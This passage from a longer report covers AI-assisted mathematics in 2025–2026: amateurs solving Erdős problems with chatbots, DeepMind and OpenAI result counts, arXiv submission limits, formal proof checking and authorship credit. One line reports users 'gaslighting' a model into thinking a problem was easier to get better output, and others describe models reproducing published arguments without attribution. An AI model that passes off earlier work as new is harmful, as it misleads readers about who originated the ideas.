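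The easiest proposal to carry out is disclosure. The Leiden Declaration asks authors to include a section in each paper on the tools and computing resources they used. Disclosure would not give anyone access to the strongest models, but it would help a hiring committee distinguish a result that took a $20 subscription from one that took $20,000 of computing. It would also help other mathematicians judge whether they could afford to try the same method. Companies differ in how much they reveal. OpenAI published the number of agents, hours and tokens behind its Navier–Stokes proof, while Google's report on First Proof gave Aletheia's computation only as multiples of what an earlier problem had required, which readers cannot convert into dollars.

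## What amateurs and students have solved with AI

The best record of what newcomers do with AI models is a public catalogue of problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He posed well over a thousand problems and offered prizes of $10 to $10,000 for some of them. From late 2025, students and amateurs gave these problems to chatbots and posted the answers on the catalogue's website. Mathematicians discussed the answers there in public, so outsiders can often see who did what.

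### What "open" means in the catalogue

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, started the Erdős problems website in 2023 with a couple of hundred problems, mostly for his own use. Some of Erdős's questions were ambiguous, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. In August 2025 he added a comment section, where strangers could have their ideas heard. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and almost finished a master's degree in mathematics. That November he posted an argument he had found without AI. Terence Tao claimed in a comment that it had a flaw, and van Doorn convinced him that it didn't.

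By the end of October 2025 the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as open. Bloom marks a problem as open if he doesn't know of a paper that solves it. Such a problem may already have been solved, because Erdős scattered his questions over many sources and some people answered them without realizing it. A 1981 paper settled problem 1089 in a passing remark.

The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of the Erdős problems, and it pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then looked for more. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Sawhney and Sellke, 2025) lists ten problems whose published solutions they found this way and ten more with notable partial progress in the literature. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to ten (!) previously unsolved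 Erdős problems." Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*.

The finds were still useful because mathematicians had been wasting time on problems that somebody had already solved. But anyone counting the "open" problems that AI has solved has to separate new proofs from old ones, which is often harder than checking the proofs.

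### A false start at Christmas

Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had left college before finishing, met on a chat server about AI. Late in 2025 they began picking problems at random from Bloom's site and giving them to a free version of ChatGPT. An AI researcher later gave each of them a ChatGPT Pro subscription. They noticed that the model made little progress when told that nobody knew the answer. Barreto described their workaround as "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is."

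On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333 and said he believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

By January 4 Barreto and Price had a solution to problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. Barreto had Aristotle, a tool from the startup Harmonic, check the proof in Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) classes 728 as a minor problem that was solved with known methods, and Barreto stresses that the argument closely follows earlier work by people. Another problem solved that month, 397, turned out to be nearly the same as a question on a 2012 test for choosing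 China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students.

### Problem 1196

Price's best-known result is a different matter, because specialists had tried the problem and failed. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers greater than 1 in which no member divides another. The set {2, 5, 9, 21} is primitive, and so is the set of all primes, but {2, 5, 10} is not, because 2 divides 10. The Erdős sum of a primitive set *A* is

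*f*(*A*) = Σ 1/(*a* log *a*), added up over every *a* in *A*,

where log is the natural logarithm. For {2, 5, 9, 21} it comes to about 0.91. Erdős showed in 1935 that the sum can't exceed some fixed number, even for infinite sets. Jared Lichtman, now at Stanford, proved in his doctoral work that the primes have the largest sum of all, about 1.64.

Large numbers add less to the sum, so one can ask how big it can get if every member of *A* is at least *x*. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that the limit falls to 1 as *x* grows, or in symbols

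*f*(*A*) ≤ 1 + *o*(1),

where *o*(1) stands for an error that shrinks to zero. Lichtman had got the limit down to about 1.399 and was stuck there.

Price knew none of this history when he gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro on April 13, 2026. He supplied only the problem statement, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). He got the proof from a single request, and the model took another half hour to lay it out as a paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. By contrast, he wrote that problem 851 had taken more than 20 follow-up requests and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of the model's time.

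The proof uses random paths that move downward through the whole numbers. From a number *n*, a path moves to *n*/*q* with probability log *p* / log *n*, where *q* divides *n* and is a power of a prime *p*. From 12, for example, *q* can be 2, 4 or 3. The path goes to 6 with probability log 2 / log 12, or about 0.28, to 3 with the same probability, and to 4 with probability log 3 / log 12, or about 0.44. These probabilities add up to 1 because 2 × 2 × 3 = 12, so log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12.

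Each number on a path divides all the numbers before it, so a path can meet a primitive set at most once. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, show how to get the conjecture from this by treating the paths as a flow. Let an amount 1/(*n* log *n*) flow out of each number *n*, divided among smaller numbers according to the probabilities above. Then:

1. The amount that flows into *n* from its multiples is almost the same as the amount that flows out. The difference is at most a constant times 1/(*n* log² *n*).
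2. The total flow from numbers at or above *x* to numbers below *x* is about 1.
3. Flow that has passed through one member of *A* never reaches another.

A member *a* carries a flow of about 1/(*a* log *a*), its term in the Erdős sum. All of that flow eventually drops below *x*, and only about 1 unit can cross *x*. So the sum is at most 1 plus the differences from step 1, which total at most a constant times 1/log *x*. This is slightly stronger than the conjecture because it also gives a rate at which the error shrinks.

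The choice of probabilities was unexpected. Number theorists often use the weight log *p* for each power of *p*, called the von Mangoldt function, to study primes, but nobody had used it to build random paths for this problem. Earlier proofs amounted to a nonrandom path that always divides by the largest prime factor, going from 12 to 4, 2 and 1. Tao told Scientific American that the people who had looked at the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one."

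### What the experts added

Price says that he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets. Barreto and the mathematicians he alerted did most of what followed:

- Barreto saw that the answer was special and notified experts. Later he found an exact formula for a weight that the random process preserves perfectly, where 1/(*n* log *n*) does so only approximately. Will Sawin of Princeton found it independently.
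- Lichtman worked out what the model was trying to say. He called its raw text "actually quite poor", though he admired the argument underneath. He and Tao wrote a shorter version.
- Tao had conjectured that a weight like Barreto's exists. He also connected the paths to existing work on random whole numbers, and asked how the model had come across the idea.

Most of this is digestion, the work of understanding, simplifying and explaining a proof after it is known to be correct. On May 4, only three weeks after Price's request, *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), a post on Tao's blog What's new, announced a paper by eight people, including Price and Barreto. The paper uses the method to settle another conjecture from 1966, problem 1217, and to give a short new proof of Lichtman's theorem about the primes.

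The paper's disclosure describes who did what in more detail than most news stories did. GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proofs of 1196 and 1217 on its own. For the theorem about the primes, people supplied the random paths and suggested two of the lemmas, and the model helped with the rest. The human authors wrote and reviewed the final proofs. Math Inc., which builds AI for formalization, used its system to produce a Lean version.

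Price's proof found readers far sooner than Thomas Royen's had, partly because the catalogue's page for 1196 named the previous record holder. The proof was also short, and Barreto could tell a specialist why it mattered.

Price may also have been lucky with the model. heise online's *Creative solution* reports that Tao warned on the forum of survivor bias, since people were running thousands of copies of these models on Erdős problems and reporting almost only the successes. He suggested that someone run the model on problem 1196 again, without internet access, and report the results either way.

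Arb Research, a consulting group, sent him ten such runs, for which it had told GPT-5.4 Pro not to search the internet. Eight produced a claimed proof, each after 37 to 67 minutes. The other two produced none, and one of those stopped after two minutes for unclear reasons. In the discussion on Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #1196*, Tao said that, on a quick reading, almost all the runs used random paths, though none put much emphasis on the von Mangoldt weights. Several reached a sharper inequality than Price's run had.

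Most people who gave this model the problem that week would probably have received a proof. That makes the model look better and Price's own part look smaller, since his contribution was deciding to ask. But Arb chose a problem that it knew the model could solve, so the eight out of ten result doesn't show how the model does on problems where Price, or anybody else, made no progress.

### Problem 659, and a range of training

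Benjamin Grayzel did more of the mathematics himself. He had majored in mathematics and government at Dartmouth and was a master's student in computer science there when he read that amateurs were solving open problems with AI. He wanted to see whether that was true. According to Dartmouth's *Student Ideates with AI on a Longstanding Math Problem*, he looked for a problem that he could understand, that few people had worked on, and whose solution would be easy to verify.

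He settled on Problem 659, which is about distances between points in the plane. A set of points has few distinct distances if the same lengths keep recurring, as in a regular grid. The problem asks for large sets that have few distinct distances overall, but at least three among any four points. Six four-point shapes have only two distances, including the square, with its side and diagonal, and a solution must avoid all six. Someone had already proposed a suitable grid and ruled out five of the shapes. Gemini 3 Pro supplied an argument for ruling out the sixth.

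Grayzel had AI check the answer a few times and then worked through the parts he could follow. He took it to Peter Doyle, a mathematics professor at Dartmouth, and then to Peter Winkler, who confirmed it. Tao and others checked it again after Grayzel posted it. They found the treatment of the last shape new but thought the model might have drawn on earlier attempts.

This may not be the first complete solution, although Dartmouth calls it that. A Google DeepMind team had also obtained a solution in December 2025, and later listed problem 659 among those whose solutions had been found in older literature.

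Neither Grayzel nor Barreto was a complete outsider, and other regulars on the site have some training too. Nat Sothanaphan, who had ChatGPT write up the solution to 728, is a software engineer. Van Doorn now uses AI heavily. He takes an idea from a model, tries to understand it, then simplifies and generalizes it. He thinks his final proofs are easier to read than ChatGPT's. Even Price, who is closest to the popular picture of an amateur who types in a question and receives a theorem, had Barreto's help.

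Follow-up work often took more effort than Price's single request. Przemek Chojecki used the paths from Problem 1196 on a related question. The note posted on Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #858* describes itself as "a messy result of back-and-forth" with several copies of GPT-5.4 Pro.

### How many attempts fail

The most careful count of failures comes from Google DeepMind, not from amateurs. In the first days of December 2025 the company ran its agent Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then marked as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, published what happened to the answers:

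| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker passed as possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely grade | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the question Erdős meant to ask | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

Fifty of the 63 correct proofs solved a problem other than the one intended. Sometimes Aletheia had misread a technical term, and sometimes the website or Erdős himself had stated the problem badly, which could make it trivial. Of the 13 proofs that solved the intended problem, nine matched solutions already in the literature. Aletheia had found five of these there and had apparently worked out the other four without consulting the earlier solutions.

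Two of the four new solutions answered only one part of a problem with several parts, and a third followed immediately from published results. The team judged that none of the four would make a research paper by itself. The team had once counted nine new solutions, and the number fell only because people kept finding older sources. An earlier version of the paper listed five, the figure that Jiang and colleagues report.

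Searching for older sources was the slowest part of the project, and it is hardest for outsiders. Any amateur can ask another model to look for errors, but it takes someone who knows the field to suspect that a result is a special case of a theorem from 1981 under a different name. A model may also reproduce an argument from its training data without attribution, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism".

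Four new solutions out of 700 is about 0.6%. In May 2026 another DeepMind team reported that its best agent had resolved 9 of 353 open problems, or 2.5%, at a few hundred dollars per problem. The rates are not strictly comparable because the second team used only problems already stated in formal logic.

By October the figures were much higher. For its release of 722 papers, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems from across mathematics and published results on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems it tried. Fourteen proofs needed repairs within days, not counting those OpenAI withdrew.

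AI had also reached harder problems by then. In August Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the catalogue for a test by the research group Epoch AI, choosing ones whose solutions would each merit a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of that caliber, so most of the problems it had solved earlier, including most of those solved by amateurs, were easier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that by October 29 people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them through OpenAI's release.

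### How many problems AI has settled

Nobody has an exact total. *Erdős problems in the AI era*, a website that tracks changes to the catalogue, counts 177 problems that went from unresolved to resolved between September 2025 and October 17, 2026. It counts 111 in the 20 months before that, so the monthly rate more than doubled. But Bloom added problems so fast that the number still unresolved rose from 640 to 645. Of the 576 resolved problems, 313 had a solution checked in Lean.

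The 177 include problems that people solved without AI and problems for which someone found an old solution. Tao started a public wiki to record what AI did in each case. Based on the wiki, Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped change the status of about 100 problems to solved since October 2025, mostly through better literature search. The number of new proofs must therefore have been well under 100 at that point. The catalogue is also updated with a delay, and had recorded no changes for the first half of October 2026, when OpenAI published its papers.

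Nobody has a full count of who made the requests either. Bloom was surprised that, until mid-May 2026, most of the new results came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, even though OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several startups were watching the site closely. On May 20 OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture, and the companies have produced the most important results since then.

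We don't know how often amateurs fail. Price and Barreto gave models whole batches of problems, and nobody has published a list of the ones that went unsolved. Bloom also describes a growing number of papers, 100 to 200 pages long, for which a model wrote the proof, checked it and wrote the text, and which no human has read or ever will. Some of them could be right. If amateurs with public models did about as well as DeepMind's agents did in the same months, they needed between 40 and 175 problems for each new solution. That is a guess, because amateurs could pick easier problems or keep trying the same one.

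### Who does what

In the successful cases, the outsider picked a problem, got a proof from the model and found somebody to read it. Experts confirmed that the result was new and worked out why it was interesting, and for problem 1196 they also turned the result into something others could use. An outsider can now be the first person to have a correct proof of a theorem that specialists wanted. That hardly ever happened before, and when it did, the outsider had nearly always found the proof themselves.

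Pasting problems into a model one at a time may be the easiest part of this work to replace. Once a company can run 4,000 problems through a stronger model, an amateur working this way has little left to find, except among problems the company skipped or failed to solve. Van Doorn's way of working should last longer, because somebody still has to understand the problems that AI has solved badly.

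Expert attention was scarce throughout. Feng and colleagues noted that models generate candidate solutions easily, while few people can judge them. When OpenAI released its unit distance proof, nine leading mathematicians, including Bloom, had already examined it and written a companion paper. Price had no such reviewers and depended on whoever happened to be reading a forum. Tao, the best known of those readers, has since stepped away from the Erdős problems to do his own work.

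## Checking and publishing when proofs are cheap to produce

A model can write a plausible mathematics paper in minutes, but an expert may need days to find out whether it is correct. A volunteer on the Erdős site can stop reading, but a journal editor or an arXiv moderator has to decide what to do with every submission. Many of the places where mathematicians publish have been changing their rules in response. The rules differ mainly in whether they screen the person, the method or the result.

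### What the extra papers cost

In an invented example, a field produces 100 papers a year, 80 of them are correct, and checking each paper takes 20 hours. Experts spend 2,000 hours checking and get 80 reliable results, or 25 hours per result. AI then raises the number of papers to 300, but only 90 are correct. Checking them all takes 6,000 hours, so the ten additional results take 4,000 more hours, or 400 hours each.

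If the experts don't have the extra 4,000 hours, they can check only 100 of the 300 papers in the 2,000 hours they have. With no way to tell the papers apart in advance, they will find about 30 correct results, compared with 80 before.

Experts can tell papers apart by the author's name. Suppose the original 100 papers still come from known authors and the other 200 come from strangers, and only ten of the strangers' papers, or 5%, are correct. An editor who ignores the strangers gets 80 correct results for the same amount of checking as before and loses ten. Most editors would accept that loss, even if they had nothing against strangers.

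The example is too simple in at least two ways. A wrong paper often takes less time to check than a correct one, because the referee can stop at the first fatal mistake, although AI-written mistakes can be hard to spot. Results also differ in value, and one of the ten that the editor missed might matter more than the other 80 combined.

### arXiv's limit on submissions

The supply of papers is growing quickly. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators, or more than one for every five papers. These totals include physics, computer science and other fields, as well as papers that moderators later rejected. Growth has been uneven, with submissions to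 the artificial intelligence category rising more than sixfold in two years, according to Avasthi (2026).

On October 1, 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers per calendar month and three under consideration at a time. Rejected papers count toward the limit. Moderators previously dealt individually with the few people who submitted far more than anyone could plausibly write. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its procedures.

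Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 3% a month over the previous two years. One month isn't enough to judge the cap, but it applies only to whoever submits the paper, so coauthors can take turns, as the astronomer who blogs as telescoper (2026) pointed out. The cap also doesn't stop large numbers of people from each submitting one bad paper.

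The limit hardly affects an outsider with a single good proof. It applies equally to a Fields Medalist and an amateur, and it restricts prolific authors most, many of whom hold academic posts. The older endorsement rule is a bigger obstacle for outsiders.

### What each venue screens

The main venues use quite different tests:

| Venue | Rule | Since | What it screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv endorsement | an established author must vouch for a new submitter; a university email address alone no longer suffices | 2004, tightened January 2026 | the person |
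| arXiv moderation | a paper must look like research and fit its category; in computer science, surveys and opinion papers need peer review first | the computer science rule dates from fall 2025 | the kind of paper |
| arXiv limit | two submissions a month | October 2026 | quantity |
| Journals | under widely used ethics guidance, authors disclose AI use and answer for the whole paper; referees then judge it | guidance from February 2023 | the method, then the result |
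| MathOverflow | anyone can post; users vote on posts and close questions below research level | 2009 | the post |
| Erdős problems site | anyone can comment; other users check the claim in public | August 2025 | the result |
| mathlib | Lean must accept the proof and a maintainer must want it | 2017 | the result |

Practice doesn't fit the classification neatly. A journal editor who wants a quick opinion may look at the author's name first, whatever the journal's policy. A person's record also matters on MathOverflow, where users need points to vote, but they earn those points by posting on the site and don't need a degree.

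Endorsement is the only rule in the table that depends on knowing someone. The January change made submitting harder for some students as well as for amateurs, because a new submitter with a university address now also needs an earlier arXiv paper in a related field or a personal endorsement. Requiring endorsement probably keeps out many bad papers, since people who generate them in bulk are unlikely to know an established author. But it can also keep out someone working alone on a correct proof, who may not know one either.

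### OpenAI's 722 papers

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers in a repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where they did not have to pass any of these tests. Under arXiv's limit, one person would have needed 30 years to submit them.

Mathematicians had some say in how OpenAI released the papers. More than two dozen Fields Medalists had signed an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research. OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an advisory board. They instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Ravi Vakil and the physicist Edward Witten. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, wrote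 that members are unpaid and, apart from confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public. He also admitted that the group might do "a terrible job" of representing mathematicians.

They had little time. OpenAI had started training the model on August 28, and by September 21 it had settled more than 100 long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. AGMAI asked mathematicians how the company should release such results and received over 600 replies. It published its recommendations on September 29, in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). A week later OpenAI followed some of them, as OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and the analysis by Leech and colleagues show:

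| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use | declined |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | used its own, while looking into alternatives |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | did so for ten results |
| State the time and cost of computing | gave estimates in hours of ChatGPT Pro use |
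| Formalize the proofs as far as possible | formalized some, and promised more |
| Say how many similar problems the model failed to solve | said that it had tried about 4,000 |
| Pay for the work of understanding the results, and let independent nonprofits choose who gets the money | promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs |

TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI refused the first request, saying that testing internal models on mathematics helps it develop better tools for scientists.

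The release contains far more correct papers than the invented example but has a similar shortage of readers. At 20 hours each, checking 722 papers would take one person about seven years of full-time work. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI withdrew three papers and by October 8 had formalized the main results of 300 of the remaining 719, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a digest of a report in The Verge. Anyone who wanted to rely on the others had to read them or trust OpenAI.

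Some papers also take more work to check than their length suggests. One 62-page paper settles Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can tell, for any polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other new papers from the same release, so a referee would have to check all three. Others should be much easier to check. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, and a reader can often verify a counterexample without retracing the search that found it.

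### Does someone have to understand the proof?

AGMAI divides papers by whether a responsible mathematician fully understands them. A mathematician who does should post a preprint, send the paper to a journal and give talks, as usual. AGMAI's special recommendations are for results that nobody yet understands. It addresses these to AI companies, which can afford literature searches, formalization and workshops.

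Liam Price can't verify the proofs he gets from a model, so he can't take the traditional route alone, and he doesn't have a company's money. He needed coauthors who understood the proof. AGMAI's distinction depends on understanding rather than a degree, but in practice an amateur may still need an expert's help to meet that standard.

Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry discussed AI and mathematical research at a meeting on October 22 and 23. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that, unless a paper says who did what, its authors collectively understand it in detail and take responsibility for its claims, even if a computer has checked the proof. The report also supports separate repositories for AI-generated results. These would take some of the load off journals, but they could easily go unread. The group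 left publication itself for a possible later summit.

### The Leiden Declaration and the journals

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* was an earlier and broader attempt to set rules. About 60 people from ten countries, including mathematicians, philosophers and historians, met in Leiden in September 2025. A smaller group then spent eight months writing the text and published it in June 2026. Jim Portegies, one of the organizers, told Scientific American that AI research in mathematics often moves "behind closed doors" because of commercial interest. For instance, Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three competition problems, but the methods took more than a year to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

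The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, which had more than 130 signatories when Gizmodo's *A new declaration warns AI could threaten the foundations of mathematics* appeared. It covers authorship, training data, and how authors and referees should behave. Authors should disclose their tools, cite earlier results precisely, and supply a formal proof where feasible. Referees should say how they used AI and take responsibility for their recommendations. These rules move some of the work of checking from the reader to the author. If better references and a formal proof of the hardest lemma cut the checking time from 20 hours to 10 per paper, the 300 papers in the example would take 3,000 hours instead of 6,000.

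The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* also suggests stricter standards that professional societies might adopt for results found with AI, such as a human description of the central argument or an outside review before submission. A professor can ask a colleague for such a review, but an amateur would first have to find a willing expert, which was already the hardest step for Price, Royen and Heegner. A rule about the use of AI can therefore end up excluding people who lack professional contacts.

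That is in tension with another clause of the declaration, which welcomes people from other disciplines and asks mathematicians to make their standards "explicit and accessible" to them. Written standards help outsiders, who would otherwise learn the rules by breaking them. But the declaration doesn't say who will read the newcomers' papers.

It also insists that results keep appearing in peer-reviewed venues, with press releases and blog posts only as a supplement. Gowers, who helped write AGMAI's recommendations, has replied that a collapse of the journal system could be beneficial. He has been trying to change that system since at least 2012, when he started a boycott of the publisher Elsevier. He later helped found *Discrete Analysis*, a journal that referees papers and leaves them on arXiv for anyone to read.

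There is a good case for his view. Most mathematicians already read new papers on arXiv, long before a journal prints them, and computers can now do part of what referees do. The journals' remaining work is largely to certify papers for hiring committees, which could find another way to judge candidates. But journals also help outsiders in a way that arXiv doesn't, because an editor has to make some decision about a paper from an unknown author and occasionally sends it to an expert. Yitang Zhang got his referees that way. If the journals collapsed and nothing replaced this, experts would choose for themselves what to read, probably papers by people they had heard of.

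Avasthi criticizes gatekeeping more broadly in a post she drafted with Claude. She objects that arXiv's limit leaves the amount of new science "set by human bandwidth instead of by how much science is being done." One could add that in mathematics, insiders write the rules. All nine members of AGMAI hold posts at well-known universities or research institutes, and a standard that requires expert understanding is easiest for experts to meet.

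The charge fits endorsement and outside review before submission fairly well, but it fits the submission limit badly, because the limit restricts people with many papers more than people with one. Removing the rules wouldn't give experts more time. Overworked moderators and editors would still have to choose what to look at, and the quickest way to choose is by the author's name, so an outsider may do better under a written rule that applies to everybody than under no rule.

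### A test that ignores the author's name

Formal proof is the most promising way for mathematicians to accept work from strangers without reading everything they send, because an amateur's file has to pass the same computer check as a professor's.

A journal or repository that used this as an admission test would have to check that the author hadn't, deliberately or accidentally, proved a weaker statement than the one advertised or added an assumption that makes the proof easy. To guard against both, AGMAI recommends that the author supply a short "challenge file" with the definitions and the statement but no proof. An expert reads only that file. A program called Comparator then confirms that the full proof establishes exactly that statement and uses only permitted assumptions.

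In the example, suppose 30 of the strangers' 200 papers come with a formal proof that Lean accepts. Ten prove the intended theorem, and the other 20 prove something easier. If an expert needs two hours to read each statement, checking all 30 takes 60 hours. That is six hours for each correct result instead of 400, so the editor no longer has a good reason to ignore strangers.

The amount of work saved depends on how hard the statement is to read. One of OpenAI's October papers was a 199-page proof that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the primes are spaced, all have real part at most 7/8. Under the Riemann hypothesis, the nontrivial zeros all have real part exactly 1/2. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses mathlib's own definition of the function, which leaves little room for error. But as of October 10, nobody had confirmed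 that all the formal statements in the release matched the original problems, and some turned out not to.

In May, OpenAI relied on outside mathematicians to check its unit distance proof, but in August it released ten results with Lean proofs instead. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes this as a change from experts reading a proof to "a certificate that re-checks itself".

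Formal proof is still easier for people who have money or work in a field that mathlib covers well. An author needs a strong model, or a lot of patience, to write the Lean code. In areas where mathlib lacks the basic definitions, the author has to write them and someone has to read them. Checking a very large proof also takes a computer that few amateurs own.

The largest proofs raise a different difficulty because they take so long to read. A person who read one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to get through the 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, and about 590 days for the 17 million on the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians have studied and taught Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for three decades, so the formal version mostly added certainty to a proof they already understood. They are now certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true,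 but they still need to find out why, which steps are new, and whether any of them would help with another problem.

Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all*, gives a historical example of how much it can matter whether a proof explains its result. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree using only arithmetic and roots. Évariste Galois later explained why, by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. Klainerman says that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's proof, whereas Galois's theory changed algebra. A proof assistant would have accepted Abel's argument, once someone had formalized it, without indicating that Galois's explanation was missing.

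Klainerman's own work on the stability of black holes also runs to more than two thousand highly technical pages, but its authors can give a seminar on the main ideas and say which step was hardest. There may be nobody who can do the same for parts of Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

A formal check also doesn't show which theorems are worth caring about. A repository could accept a million correct theorems that nobody wants. Experts would then have to choose among them, and they might well go back to choosing by author.

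### Checking in public

Several new sites try to organize the reading that is left to people. Palomar is a registry of results that Lean has verified. ProofForum is for AI-generated proofs that people must still check. The mathematician Marco Trombetti of the University of Naples started it with a few friends and colleagues, and he compares it to GitHub in *ProofForum* (Trombetti 2026). Users can point out gaps, repair them, note that a result is already known, simplify the argument or eventually certify that the proof appears to be correct. Trombetti hopes that a result will gradually gain "collective mathematical confidence", regardless of who generated it.

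A journal checks a paper in private before publishing it, and readers usually never see the referee reports. On ProofForum, the paper appears first and objections stay visible beside it. This should help outsiders, because they can post a paper without an arXiv endorsement and readers can see how much checking it has had. It might also save effort when several people give the same problem to a model, since the later ones can see what the first person tried and where it failed.

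The danger is that the number of papers will grow much faster than the number of readers. ProofForum's founder, Trombetti, has posted AI-generated solutions to problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running collection of questions about groups, without checking every detail. He says this is partly the point of the experiment, but it also leaves other people to finish his work. If many users do the same, ProofForum will have the 300 papers from the example and no additional experts to check them.

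Earlier public reviews, such as those of Deolalikar's and Price's proofs, worked because readers already had a reason to care. A general site for AI-generated proofs has no such audience, so it would probably do better if it sorted papers by problem and alerted people who had worked on each one.

ProofForum could also give readers a better reason to take part, because it would record who found a gap in a proof and who repaired it. A referee's report is usually anonymous and does little for the referee's career. Trombetti argues that someone who turns fifty machine-written pages into five readable ones has made "a real intellectual contribution". Whether a young mathematician can justify spending a month on such work depends on whether hiring committees agree.

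## Who gets credit for a proof found with AI

A name on a mathematics paper used to mean that the person had the idea, understood the proof and would answer for its mistakes. Nobody had to decide which of these earned credit, because people could rarely find a proof without understanding it. With AI, a different person can fill each role, and sometimes a role goes unfilled.

### How the roles came apart

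Credit in mathematics never exactly matched who did the work. Mathematicians usually list authors alphabetically, so a byline doesn't show who had the idea. GIMPS shares credit for a prime with volunteers who tested other numbers, and Doron Zeilberger shared credit with a computer. But readers could assume that the authors had collectively found and understood the argument.

Liam Price had a correct proof of problem 1196, but he hadn't come up with the idea and couldn't verify the argument. Professionals can end up in a similar position. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had a computer-checked proof about fluids on August 22, 2026, and then spent weeks trying to understand it. During those weeks, they could vouch for the theorem but couldn't yet explain its proof. Buckmaster called the AI's first version "the most horrendous I have ever read", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved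 One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

AGMAI, the mathematicians' advisory group on AI, holds that authors should understand the argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for the paper. These conditions don't include having the idea for the proof. Until recently, authors who met them had nearly always come up with the idea themselves or had a coauthor who did.

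Responsibility has also split into answering for the proof and answering for where its ideas came from. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results that an internal version of its Astra model had produced for roughly $2,000 in tokens. The company argued in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and genuine human work. Its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean code, and the company took responsibility for correctness.

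Mathematicians soon found that the papers used ideas OpenAI had not properly credited. One result limits how tightly balls can be packed in spaces of very high dimension. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said he recognized the result's central argument from a paper he and a collaborator had published in 2016. Another result, in group theory, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, although OpenAI had announced that there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade.

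Miller thought this pointed to research misconduct. But Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in the paper, and he blamed the company's publicity. OpenAI corrected the announcement and replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians.

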